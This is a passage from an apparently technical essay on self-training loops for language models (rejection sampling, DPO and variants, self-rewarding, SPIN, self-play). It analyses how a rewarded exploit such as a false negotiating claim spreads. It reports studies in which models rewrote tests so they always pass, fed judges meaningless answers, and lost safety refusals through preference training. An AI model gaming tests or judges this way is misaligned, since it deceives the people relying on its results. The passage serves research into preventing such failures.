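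Keeping the exploit rare takes much more data from the original model. While the exploit is rare, best-of-16 multiplies its share by about 16. Mixing in a fraction $\alpha$ of original data reduces that factor to $16(1-\alpha)$, which is below 1 only when $\alpha$ exceeds 93.75%. The false claim's share would level off near 7% with 90% original data, and near 0.4% with 95%. At 95%, however, the model could learn something new from only a twentieth of the data, so honest skills would also improve slowly.

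The same proportion, $1 - 1/K$, appears in the theory of soft selection. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the share of original data exceeds this proportion, the KL divergence from the original model stays bounded for any number of rounds. With K = 16 and 95% original data, the bound is about 1.6 nats. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the loop settles on a single policy and small scoring errors have limited effects. In this example, scoring errors of up to 0.1 could change the probability of any behaviour by at most 10 percentage points. It is an open question whether the loop always settles when the share of original data is smaller.

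These guarantees cover the worst case, and less real data can be enough in practice. In the image experiment with the seemingly neutral score, a training mix of two-thirds real pictures kept the ten classes roughly equal while the average score still rose.

### Two parties with different preferences

Often there are two judges rather than one, because developers select outputs first and users then select again by sharing or upvoting what they like. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this with two parties, the Owner and the Public. In each round, the Owner picks from the model's outputs and the model trains on those picks. The Public then picks from the new model's outputs, and its picks join the data pool for later rounds.

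The outcome depends on how far the Owner's top-scoring outputs overlap with the Public's. If both give their top score to the same outputs, the model converges on those exponentially fast. If the two sets overlap partly, only the outputs in both survive. If they don't overlap, the Owner's top-scoring outputs survive, and the Public only influences which of them become most common.

Suppose the Owner is a flawed automatic judge and the Public is a group of people who dislike the exploit. If some honest outputs also get the judge's top score and are among the Public's favourites, the theory predicts that the exploit will disappear. If only exploits get the top score, the Public has nothing else to choose from.

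The Owner has an advantage partly because, in this setup, the model trains directly on the Owner's picks, while the Public can influence it only through the dataset. If both selections shaped every round equally, the formula from Ferbach and colleagues would multiply each output's probability by both weights, and the loop would favour the output with the highest total of the two scores. An output that both parties liked fairly well could then beat either one's favourite. Whether users can correct a flawed judge therefore depends on how directly their choices enter the training data.

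Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the Owner and the Public favour different outputs, no such loop can simultaneously preserve outputs that only one party favours, give both parties equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model. They tested the theory with GPT-2, a small language model, using sentence length as the preference. When the Public wanted five or six words and the Owner wanted fewer, the sentences first moved to the Owner's range and then settled at around four words. The test is simple, and the theory assumes fixed preferences and perfect copying.

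A second paper from the same group, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), has a more hopeful result. In its setup, each selection uses one of two scores, chosen at random. If the scores favour clearly different outputs and no other outputs gain from the selection, the model settles on a stable mixture of both kinds, roughly in proportion to how often each score is used. If a flawed judge made half of the selections, the exploit would therefore make up about half of all outputs instead of taking over completely.

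The balance was more fragile in their image experiment. They measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is zero when every picture belongs to one class and about 2.3 when all ten are equally common. An even split between two scores gave 1.10, but a 30:70 split gave only 0.04, about the same as a single score. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when models train on each other's outputs, more human selection can leave them less aligned with people's preferences.

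### Discovery is a lottery

In the formulas, an exploit with a probability of 0.1% always appears in the data at that rate, but a round of about 1,000 trajectories often contains no example of it. With 64 starting positions and 16 attempts at each, the chance that exactly one position produces a false claim is 37%, and the chance that two or more do is 27%. One winning false claim makes up 1.6% of the training set, and two make up 3.1%. If the model copied these shares exactly, the expected share after the second round would be 0%, 22% or 40%, depending on whether the first round produced none, one or two, so the formula's 22.6% is an average over very different runs.

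If the exploit doesn't appear in the first round, a real model still gives it some probability and may produce it in a later round, whereas a perfect copier never could. An exploit with a starting rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten such rounds, if nothing else changes its rate. Most runs would therefore look safe, and a developer who repeated the training with more samples could get a different result.

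Experiments with reinforcement learning show the same kind of variation. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with loopholes, and defined takeover as the first time at least half of a model's attempts exploited one. The timing of takeover varied considerably between repeated runs of the same recipe. Using the median of five runs to predict the median of five others with identical settings gave an average error of 23.5%. A higher initial rate of exploitation did not always mean an earlier takeover, because task order and learning rate also mattered. More attempts per task made takeover earlier, as the best-of-N formula would suggest, but these runs don't test that formula directly because the model was updated at every step.

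In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat on programming tasks by rewriting the test so that it always passed, but only after fine-tuning had introduced the behaviour. Reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to about 96%. A 3-billion-parameter model found a different exploit through reinforcement learning alone. It changed the problem to fit an answer it could produce, and its cheating rate reached about 60%.

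### What real models copy

Real models also learn less from each round than the ideal learner. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model to imitate the best of eight samples, its outputs ranked lower on the judge's scale than those of models trained with their other objectives. If imperfect copying gave each round of best-of-16 only the effect of best-of-4, the false claim would still reach 98%, but in six rounds instead of three.

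Generalisation can have the opposite effect. The ideal learner treats every output separately, but a real model that learns to make false claims about hats may also start making them about books. Deng and colleagues include this in their simulation by letting results on one task affect the model's behaviour on others. An exploit can then spread to tasks where no selected example contained it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the most direct test of the growth formula's components. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems using GRPO, with other language models as judges. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind, and no exploit took hold in control runs of 300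 steps. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the fine-tuning data at different rates before reinforcement learning.

They predicted that the first exploit to take hold would be the one with the highest *exposure*, meaning how often the model produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. This was correct in all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, while predictions from the judge's error rate alone were correct in only 6. Each exploit collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before taking hold, so a single lucky success was far from enough under GRPO.

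Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original model had solved about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for the easy ones. The threshold formula suggests why. If the judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time, the exploit is accepted about 3.6 times as often as an ordinary attempt on the hard problems, but only 0.8 times as often on the easy ones, where it should become less common. GRPO adds to this effect by giving more weight to a success when the other attempts in its group fail.

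Exposure predicted which exploit took hold first, but not always which one lasted. In the threshold formula, a strategy's share of the data after $t$ rounds is proportional to $p_0 a^t$, where $p_0$ is its starting rate and $a$ is its acceptance rate. Because the acceptance rate counts in every round and the starting rate only once, a strategy that passes more reliably should eventually overtake one that started out more common. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added two patterns and gave a large head start to the one the judge accepted less often. In three of these runs, the more common pattern took hold first, but the more reliable one had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the more reliable pattern had already disappeared from the model's outputs, so the judge could not reward it.

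## DPO: learning from the best and worst trajectories together

Rejection sampling discards the losing trajectories, although they take as much compute to generate as the winners. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. Each training example is a pair, and training makes the preferred trajectory more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for a fixed set of human comparisons. In *iterative DPO*, the current policy generates new trajectories each round, a judge ranks them, and developers train on pairs from the ranking.

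### Building the pairs

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual rule of pairing the most preferred of K attempts at a prompt with the least preferred. In the earlier example with four attempts at each of three starting positions, this gives 8 over 0 at position A, 5 over 0 at B and 10 over 0 at C, where the 10 is a false claim. The preferred trajectories are the same ones that best-of-four selects, so one in three is again the false claim. An honest deal can be preferred or rejected, but the false claim can never be rejected, because nothing scores above 10 and developers usually discard ties.

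Both trajectories in a pair must come from the same starting position. Suppose the developers paired a trajectory that scored 8 from position A with one that scored 5 from position B. The 5 was the best result at position B, yet training would make that trajectory less likely, perhaps only because position B was harder. The two sides of a single game can't form a pair either, since each player has its own point values and therefore a different prompt.

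If two trajectories open with the same messages, such as a greeting, those messages cancel out of the DPO loss, and training acts only on the messages from the first difference onward. This improves on rejection sampling, which gives every token in a kept trajectory the same weight. The advantage disappears when the trajectories differ from the first message. The partner then replies to different messages, the conversations diverge further, and the pair doesn't show which of the many differences affected the score. Developers could avoid this by replaying a game up to a chosen turn and sampling several continuations from there.

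### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the objective that came up with soft selection, the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, and the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

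Here $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible output, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the score instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

They then assume that preferences follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. This probability is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because both outputs answer the same prompt, $\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and asking it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

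$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\right)\right], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The preferred output is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The *implicit reward* $\hat r(y)$ is the reward for which the current policy would be optimal. The loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters only through the reference model.

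A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the policy moves further to fit the same score gap. To fit a gap of 0.2, it has to multiply the odds of the better output by about 1.2 if $\beta$ is 1, and by about 7.4 if $\beta$ is 0.1.

### One training step

In the pair from position C, the game with the false claim ranked above one that ended without a deal. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that the judge prefers the false-claim game is 50%. One gradient step raises the log-probability of what the player wrote in the false-claim game and lowers the log-probability of what it wrote in the failed game. The size of the step is proportional to $\beta$ and to the model's current probability of the wrong ranking, here 50%.

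Suppose that after several steps the false-claim trajectory is twice as probable as before and the failed one half as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the predicted preference for the false-claim trajectory has risen only to 53.5%, so the pair's weight in the gradient is almost as large as it was at the start. That weight falls to 10% only after the ratio between the two probabilities has grown about 3.5 billion-fold. In long trajectories, small changes per token can add up to this much. If each trajectory contains 300 of the player's tokens, the ratio grows that much when every token in the preferred trajectory becomes about 4% more probable and every token in the rejected one about 4% less probable.

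Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The weight depends on the model's own probabilities, not the judge's scores, so at the start of training a pair scored 10 and 0 counts no more than a pair scored 8 and 7.

### When the partner's replies are partly luck

The derivation above treats the output as one answer, but a game alternates between the player's messages and the partner's. Multi-turn DPO adds up the log-ratios over the player's own tokens. The partner's messages drop out, because training the player does not change how probable they were. However, this version is exact only if the partner's replies are predictable. With a partner that replies at random, the policy that maximises the same objective satisfies

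$$\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} = R(\tau) - V(x) - L(\tau)$$

$V(x)$ is the best policy's expected reward from the starting position, minus the KL penalty. It is the same for both trajectories in a pair, so it cancels. $L(\tau)$ is the player's luck, the total amount by which the partner's replies were better for the player than average. Multi-turn DPO leaves this term out, so it credits the player with its partner's mistakes.

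Suppose a player demands every item, and its partner gives in one time in ten. When the partner gives in, the demand scores 10 and is chosen over a modest offer that earned 5, even though the demand averages only 1 point. Much of this error evens out over many pairs, because the demand appears in far more rejected trajectories than chosen ones, but it may not with only a few games per starting position.

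### The reference model over rounds

The original model is the reference in the first round. In later rounds, developers can keep it or reset the reference to the latest policy, and this choice strongly affects how far a rare exploit can spread.

Divide the bargaining game's points by 10, so that scores run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a false claim scores 0.2 more than honest play. With $\beta$ at 0.1, one perfectly fitted round multiplies the odds of a false claim by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, as in the soft-selection example. If the developers reset the reference after every round, these factors multiply, and after $k$ rounds the ideal policy is

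$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Without resets, every round has the same ideal policy, because under the Bradley–Terry model that policy does not depend on which pairs the developers sampled. New trajectories can make the estimate of the policy more accurate, but they don't change the policy itself. The table shows the share of trajectories with a false claim, starting from 0.1%.

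| Round | Reference reset to latest policy | Reference halfway between the two | Original model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

As with soft selection, the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens every round, so four rounds at a constant $\beta$ of 0.1, with the reference model reset each round, have the same effect as one round at a $\beta$ of 0.025.

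The middle column uses a compromise from *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). The reference is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original model as the reference and $\alpha = 1$ resets it to the current model each round. If the score gap is constant, the total tilt cannot exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the tilt from one round. False claims level off at 5.2% with $\alpha = 0.5$, but with $\alpha = 0.75$ they would still reach 75%, only more slowly.

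Chen and colleagues prove similar results for IPO, a relative of DPO. If the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking and don't weaken as answers get further apart in it, full resetting eventually puts all the probability on the top-ranked answer. Partial resetting can get arbitrarily close to this but does not reach it. If the preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, full resetting can make the policy keep oscillating. They report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO. In simulations based on human ratings of sets of four answers, more resetting or larger updates led to nearly deterministic policies wherever the ranking was consistent. These simulations changed the four answers' probabilities directly, without training a language model, so they test the theory's equations more than its assumptions about real models.

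Resetting the reference model is useful because the factor of 7.4 limits skills as well as exploits. With a fixed reference, a useful negotiating move that starts at 0.1% would stay near 0.7%. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares plain DPO with TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. On a chatbot benchmark that corrects for answer length, two versions of TR-DPO had reported win rates of 42.8% and 43.5%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. In the paper's own tests on human dialogue preferences, TR-DPO moved the policy further from the original model than DPO did. The updates were meant to reduce over-optimisation, so the extra distance is not by itself evidence of harm, but it gives an exploit more room to grow.

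### Labels that never vary

The fixed reference holds false claims at 0.7% only if the judge is inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.2 means that the false claim wins 55% of comparisons with honest play. But a program that compares points picks a 10 over an 8 every time, and no finite gap gives a 100% win rate. The loss therefore keeps falling as the false claim becomes more probable relative to honest play, and the reference model doesn't limit this increase, whatever the value of $\beta$. Even a 90% win rate implies a gap of 2.2, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion and take the false claim from 0.1% to almost 100% in a single round.

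Human judges don't entirely solve this problem. People disagree, but developers often collect only one label per pair, and a long conversation almost never occurs twice, so each pair looks as if every judge would have agreed on it. In practice, a small learning rate, early stopping and the model's tendency to treat similar pairs alike limit how far training moves the model.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the weakness to the missing reward model. Fitting a separate reward model smooths out the preferences before policy training, and DPO skips that step. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues question the assumption that pointwise scores can stand in for pairwise preferences. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises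 the probability of winning a comparison, again with a KL penalty. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the incentive to favour any output is limited. In practice, IPO uses a squared error to push the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

In the bargaining example, if a false claim beats every honest game and honest games beat each other half the time, one round of ideal IPO would multiply the odds of a false claim by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this factor is about 148, which raises the share of false claims from 0.1% to 13%. The penalty now limits the shift, but developers must still choose a suitable $\beta$, and the shifts still accumulate if they reset the reference model between rounds.

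Another remedy is to train on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai train a separate preference model and use its estimates, such as a 70% chance that the first answer is better. In controlled tests on human dialogue data, with a stronger reward model standing in for the true preferences, the preference model was more accurate on newly generated answers than the implicit reward of a DPO policy trained on the same data. They consider this a large part of why iterative DPO, which uses a separate preference model to rank each round's samples, outperforms DPO on a fixed dataset. These soft labels can restrain an exploit only if the preference model's estimates for it are uncertain. If the model gave false claims a high probability of being better, the policy would be trained on that same high probability.

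### When the preferred trajectory loses probability

DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of the two outputs in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this does not keep either probability close to its original value. Suppose the preferred and rejected strategies each start at 10%, and all other strategies share the remaining 80%. If training moves the first two to 5% and 1%, the loss falls because the preferred strategy is now five times as probable as the rejected one. But the preferred strategy has halved in probability, and the strategies that nobody compared have gone from 80% to 94%.

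Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They show it by training three small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. In one case, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In every run of this kind, the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training.

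Their explanation starts with how a language model represents words. Each word is a list of numbers, or vector, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. DPO pushes the model in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of their shared meaning, and what remains may point toward something unrelated or even opposite. For longer answers, a similar comparison of the model's internal states gives a score for how alike the preferred and rejected answers are. In tests on two chat datasets, pairs with higher similarity scores caused larger losses of probability, but the number of differences in wording did not predict these losses.

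The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe requests and used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which the researchers ranked using another reward model. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a smaller Gemma model. No pair favored a harmful answer over a refusal, but some favored one harmful answer over another. Those pairs were not the only cause, because refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals. Training had shifted probability from refusals to harmful answers.

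Self-play may run into the same problem in later rounds. Early on, the best bargaining game ends in a deal and the worst does not, so the two are quite different. Once nearly every game ends in a deal, the best and worst may differ only in who got the last hat. Training on such similar pairs could make the model more likely to produce behaviour that appears in neither game, including exploits that the judge has never scored. The next round's judge would then score those exploits, and selection would reinforce any that scored highly. No experiment described here has tested this sequence in self-play.

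*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) traces a related failure to extrapolation. A real model can't adjust the probability of each output separately, so fitting the pairs also changes the implicit rewards of outputs outside the data, and these can be badly wrong. The paper constructs a case in which DPO lowers the probability of everything in the dataset in favour of an output whose implicit reward is wrongly high. A large enough $\beta$ prevents this, but also stops the model from learning much. The paper instead proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than the KL penalty when an output becomes much more probable than it was in the reference model.

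### Adding an imitation term

A simpler remedy brings back part of rejection sampling. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred output, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added imitation term, which penalises the model for lowering the probability of the preferred output. The penalty therefore applies when DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs by making both less likely.

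They tested this on school mathematics problems with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers formed 10 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. After one round, plain DPO reached 61.8% accuracy, and adding the imitation term raised this to 73.1%. The probability of correct solutions fell during plain DPO and rose with the extra term. Imitation alone reached 65.2%. It raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, probably because the two kinds share most of their wording.

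Pang and colleagues continued to a fourth round, each time starting from the latest model and using it as the new reference. Accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in rounds two to four. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, so more data alone does not explain the second round's gain. For the third round, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to still get enough incorrect solutions to form pairs.

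In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, an imitation term also prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose preferred and rejected outputs were least alike worked better, raising refusal rates well above their starting level. Neither remedy tests whether the preferred output should have been preferred. If that output is a false claim, the imitation term keeps its probability from falling as effectively as it would for a correct solution. Filtering by similarity could even favour such pairs, if false claims tend to look less like the rejected games than honest deals do.

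### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down without pairs

Users rarely see two versions of the same conversation. They are more likely to give one conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, learns from such ratings directly. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, it takes the same log-ratio as DPO, $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, compares it with a baseline $z_0$, and assigns each output a value:

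$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)) & \text{for a thumbs-up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)) & \text{for a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

Training maximises this value. An output with a thumbs-up gains value as it becomes more probable than under the reference model, and one with a thumbs-down gains value as it becomes less probable. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, an output already far on the correct side of the baseline has little further effect. Developers can use the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to make one kind of rating count more.

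In one test, *KTO* (2024) discarded 90% of the good examples, leaving ten bad ones for every good one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the rest matched or exceeded the same model trained with DPO. The method suits self-play on hard tasks, where most attempts fail and many starting positions produce no winner to pair with a loser.

Without pairs, though, nothing controls for the starting position, so a mediocre game from an easy position may get a thumbs-up when excellent play from a hopeless one gets a thumbs-down. A user who believes a false claim will also approve of it, and has no second conversation to compare it with that might raise suspicion. A later section describes what happened when researchers trained models with KTO on ratings from simulated users.

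### Models that judge their own answers

Developers can also have the model judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to follow instructions and to grade answers on a five-point scale. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded each three times. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to write and grade the answers. Adding only the best answers to the training data, as rejection sampling would, did not help.

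Over two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also became slightly better at grading, agreeing with human rankings in 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. The researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison. However, the average answer more than doubled in length, and automatic judges are known to favour long answers. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues say that longer answers may explain some of the gain, and they leave open whether the model can learn to exploit its own grading.

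More rounds don't always help. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran similar loops for three rounds, starting from models already trained with DPO. It reports that a Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%, when its training pairs came from a language model acting as judge. The paper's own method, which uses the implicit reward as the judge, also got worse in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed.

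A model that grades its own games may miss exploits because it has the same blind spots in both roles. If it treats its partner's silence as agreement while playing, it is likely to do so again while grading. An independent judge might make the same mistake, but there is no particular reason to expect it to.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theory of when such loops succeed. In their version the model does not grade anything. The reward for an output is its log-probability under the current policy, so the model learns to prefer what it already finds most likely. With the reference reset each round, the ideal update is

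$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

At a $\beta$ of 1, every round squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs. A false claim that is a hundredth as probable as the most probable honest message becomes a ten-thousandth as probable after one round. One that is already twice as probable as any honest message becomes 4, 16 and then 256 times as probable. Rewarding confidence therefore suppresses rare exploits and reinforces common ones. An outside judge that overrates a rare exploit has the opposite effect in the first few rounds, making that exploit more common.

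Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail when the original model is too uncertain. Failure here means that the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 50% or less, so a model that is confidently wrong does not count as a failure. They measure uncertainty with a *condition number*, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that answer typically has a probability of 1%, the condition number is 100. The higher the number, the more samples a single round needs to be reliable. Over repeated rounds, the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly with the square root of the number of samples. The proof assumes that the model's most likely answer always keeps some minimum probability and a clear lead over the second most likely. The theory helps to explain why self-rewarding loops become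 stable, but it does not cover a model that grades answers against written criteria, as Yuan and colleagues' model did.

### SPIN: self-play against human examples

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) uses nearly the same loss as DPO but no scores. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with prompts and answers from an existing fine-tuning dataset, which they treat as human-written. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts and is then trained on pairs in which the dataset's answer is preferred and its own answer is rejected. The new model supplies the rejected answers for the next round.

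The method is called self-play because the new model learns to tell the dataset's answers from those of its previous version, which acts as the opponent. The two versions never play a game or converse. With 50,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the original dataset brought little or no improvement.

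SPIN uses the previous model as the reference in each round, as DPO with resets does, but the tilts do not accumulate without limit. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. By then, the preferred and rejected answers are alike on average, so the model has nothing left to learn from them. SPIN therefore cannot take a model beyond the people who wrote the dataset's answers.

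Because there is no judge, a false claim can't earn a high score. If the human players in a bargaining dataset never made false claims, every false claim the model made would be on the rejected side, and training would make such claims rarer. If the humans made false claims in 5% of their games, a perfectly trained model would also make them in 5% of its games.

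## Playing against a copy, a scripted agent or a fixed model

In a two-player game, a trajectory's score depends on both players, so the same demand can earn 10 points with one partner and nothing with another. The choice of partner therefore affects which behaviour scores well enough to enter the training set.

### Where self-play has a guarantee

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a *value* $v$, the average result that each side can secure whatever the opponent does:

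$$\max_{x}\min_{y} u(x,y) = \min_{y}\max_{x} u(x,y) = v$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' strategies, which may be random, and $u$ is the first player's average score. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player can guarantee it against a copy or any other opponent by choosing each move at random a third of the time. Liao and colleagues note that in certain two-player zero-sum games, self-play is theoretically guaranteed to find an optimal policy, given enough model capacity and computing power.

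The guarantee covers particular procedures, which don't necessarily include imitating the winners. Suppose an ideal learner plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy and trains on the winning side of each game. It starts with rock in 50% of games, paper in 30% and scissors in 20%. Two rounds later the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, and after six rounds they return to their starting values. The learner never settles, but its average over the six rounds is exactly a third for each move, which is the optimal strategy. *Fictitious play*, a classic procedure that does have a guarantee, uses such averages by training each new version to respond to the average play of all earlier ones.

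Cooperative games and mixed games such as bargaining have no such guarantee. They may have several good strategies that don't work together, and playing against a copy doesn't show which one a stranger will use.

### Conventions that only copies share

A small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share one score, 10 points for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or off, or she can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Leaving out the option of ending the game early for a point or less, the payoffs are:

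| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for a cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice turns the light on for a dog | −10 | 10 |
| Alice removes the wall | 5 | 5 |

Suppose one model plays both roles and developers keep only the games that score 10. When the model uses the light, it follows the convention "on means cat" 55% of the time in each role. Both players follow that convention in about 30% of the games that use the light, and both follow the opposite one in about 20%. An ideal learner trained on these matching games moves to 60%. Each round of training squares the odds, so after four rounds the model uses "on means cat" 96% of the time. Removing the wall earns only 5, so it drops out of the training data in the first round.

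A second training run could, by chance, end with the opposite convention. Each model would then score 10 with its own copy and −10 with the other model, although removing the wall would have earned 5 with any partner. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. Researchers usually test for this with *cross-play*, which pairs players from separate training runs.

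Language models have conventions of their own even without training on the game. In the experiments by Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean cat and did well when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read the same light as dog, and each model wrote in its reasoning that its own choice was natural. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy generally made coordination worse. When told this, GPT-5.2 playing Alice removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

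Newer models do much better when they can write and test a program. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, used Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks with limited information prepare and deliver meals. These are average scores over six kitchen layouts:

| Method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
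| Fictitious co-play (a varied population of partners) | 58 | 16 |
| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The language models revised their programs using only games in which the program played itself, and their own weights never changed. However, their instructions specified that the program would have to work with strangers, so they could reject a private convention even when it scored well. A loop that selects trajectories by self-play score lacks this information. The results therefore show that a capable learner can get general skills from self-play when that is its goal, but not that selection by score will produce them.

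For a simple cross-play test, developers could repeat the whole loop with a different random seed and pair the two final models. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found that, for one coordination algorithm, tests between seeds were a reasonable proxy for tests between independently written implementations. That finding should be applied to language models with more caution, because two runs that start from the same model inherit the same habits. Two runs that started from Gemini 3 Pro, for example, would probably both settle on "on means cat" and pass the test. Using a person or a model from another family as the partner would make an accidental pass less likely.

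### One opponent and its weaknesses

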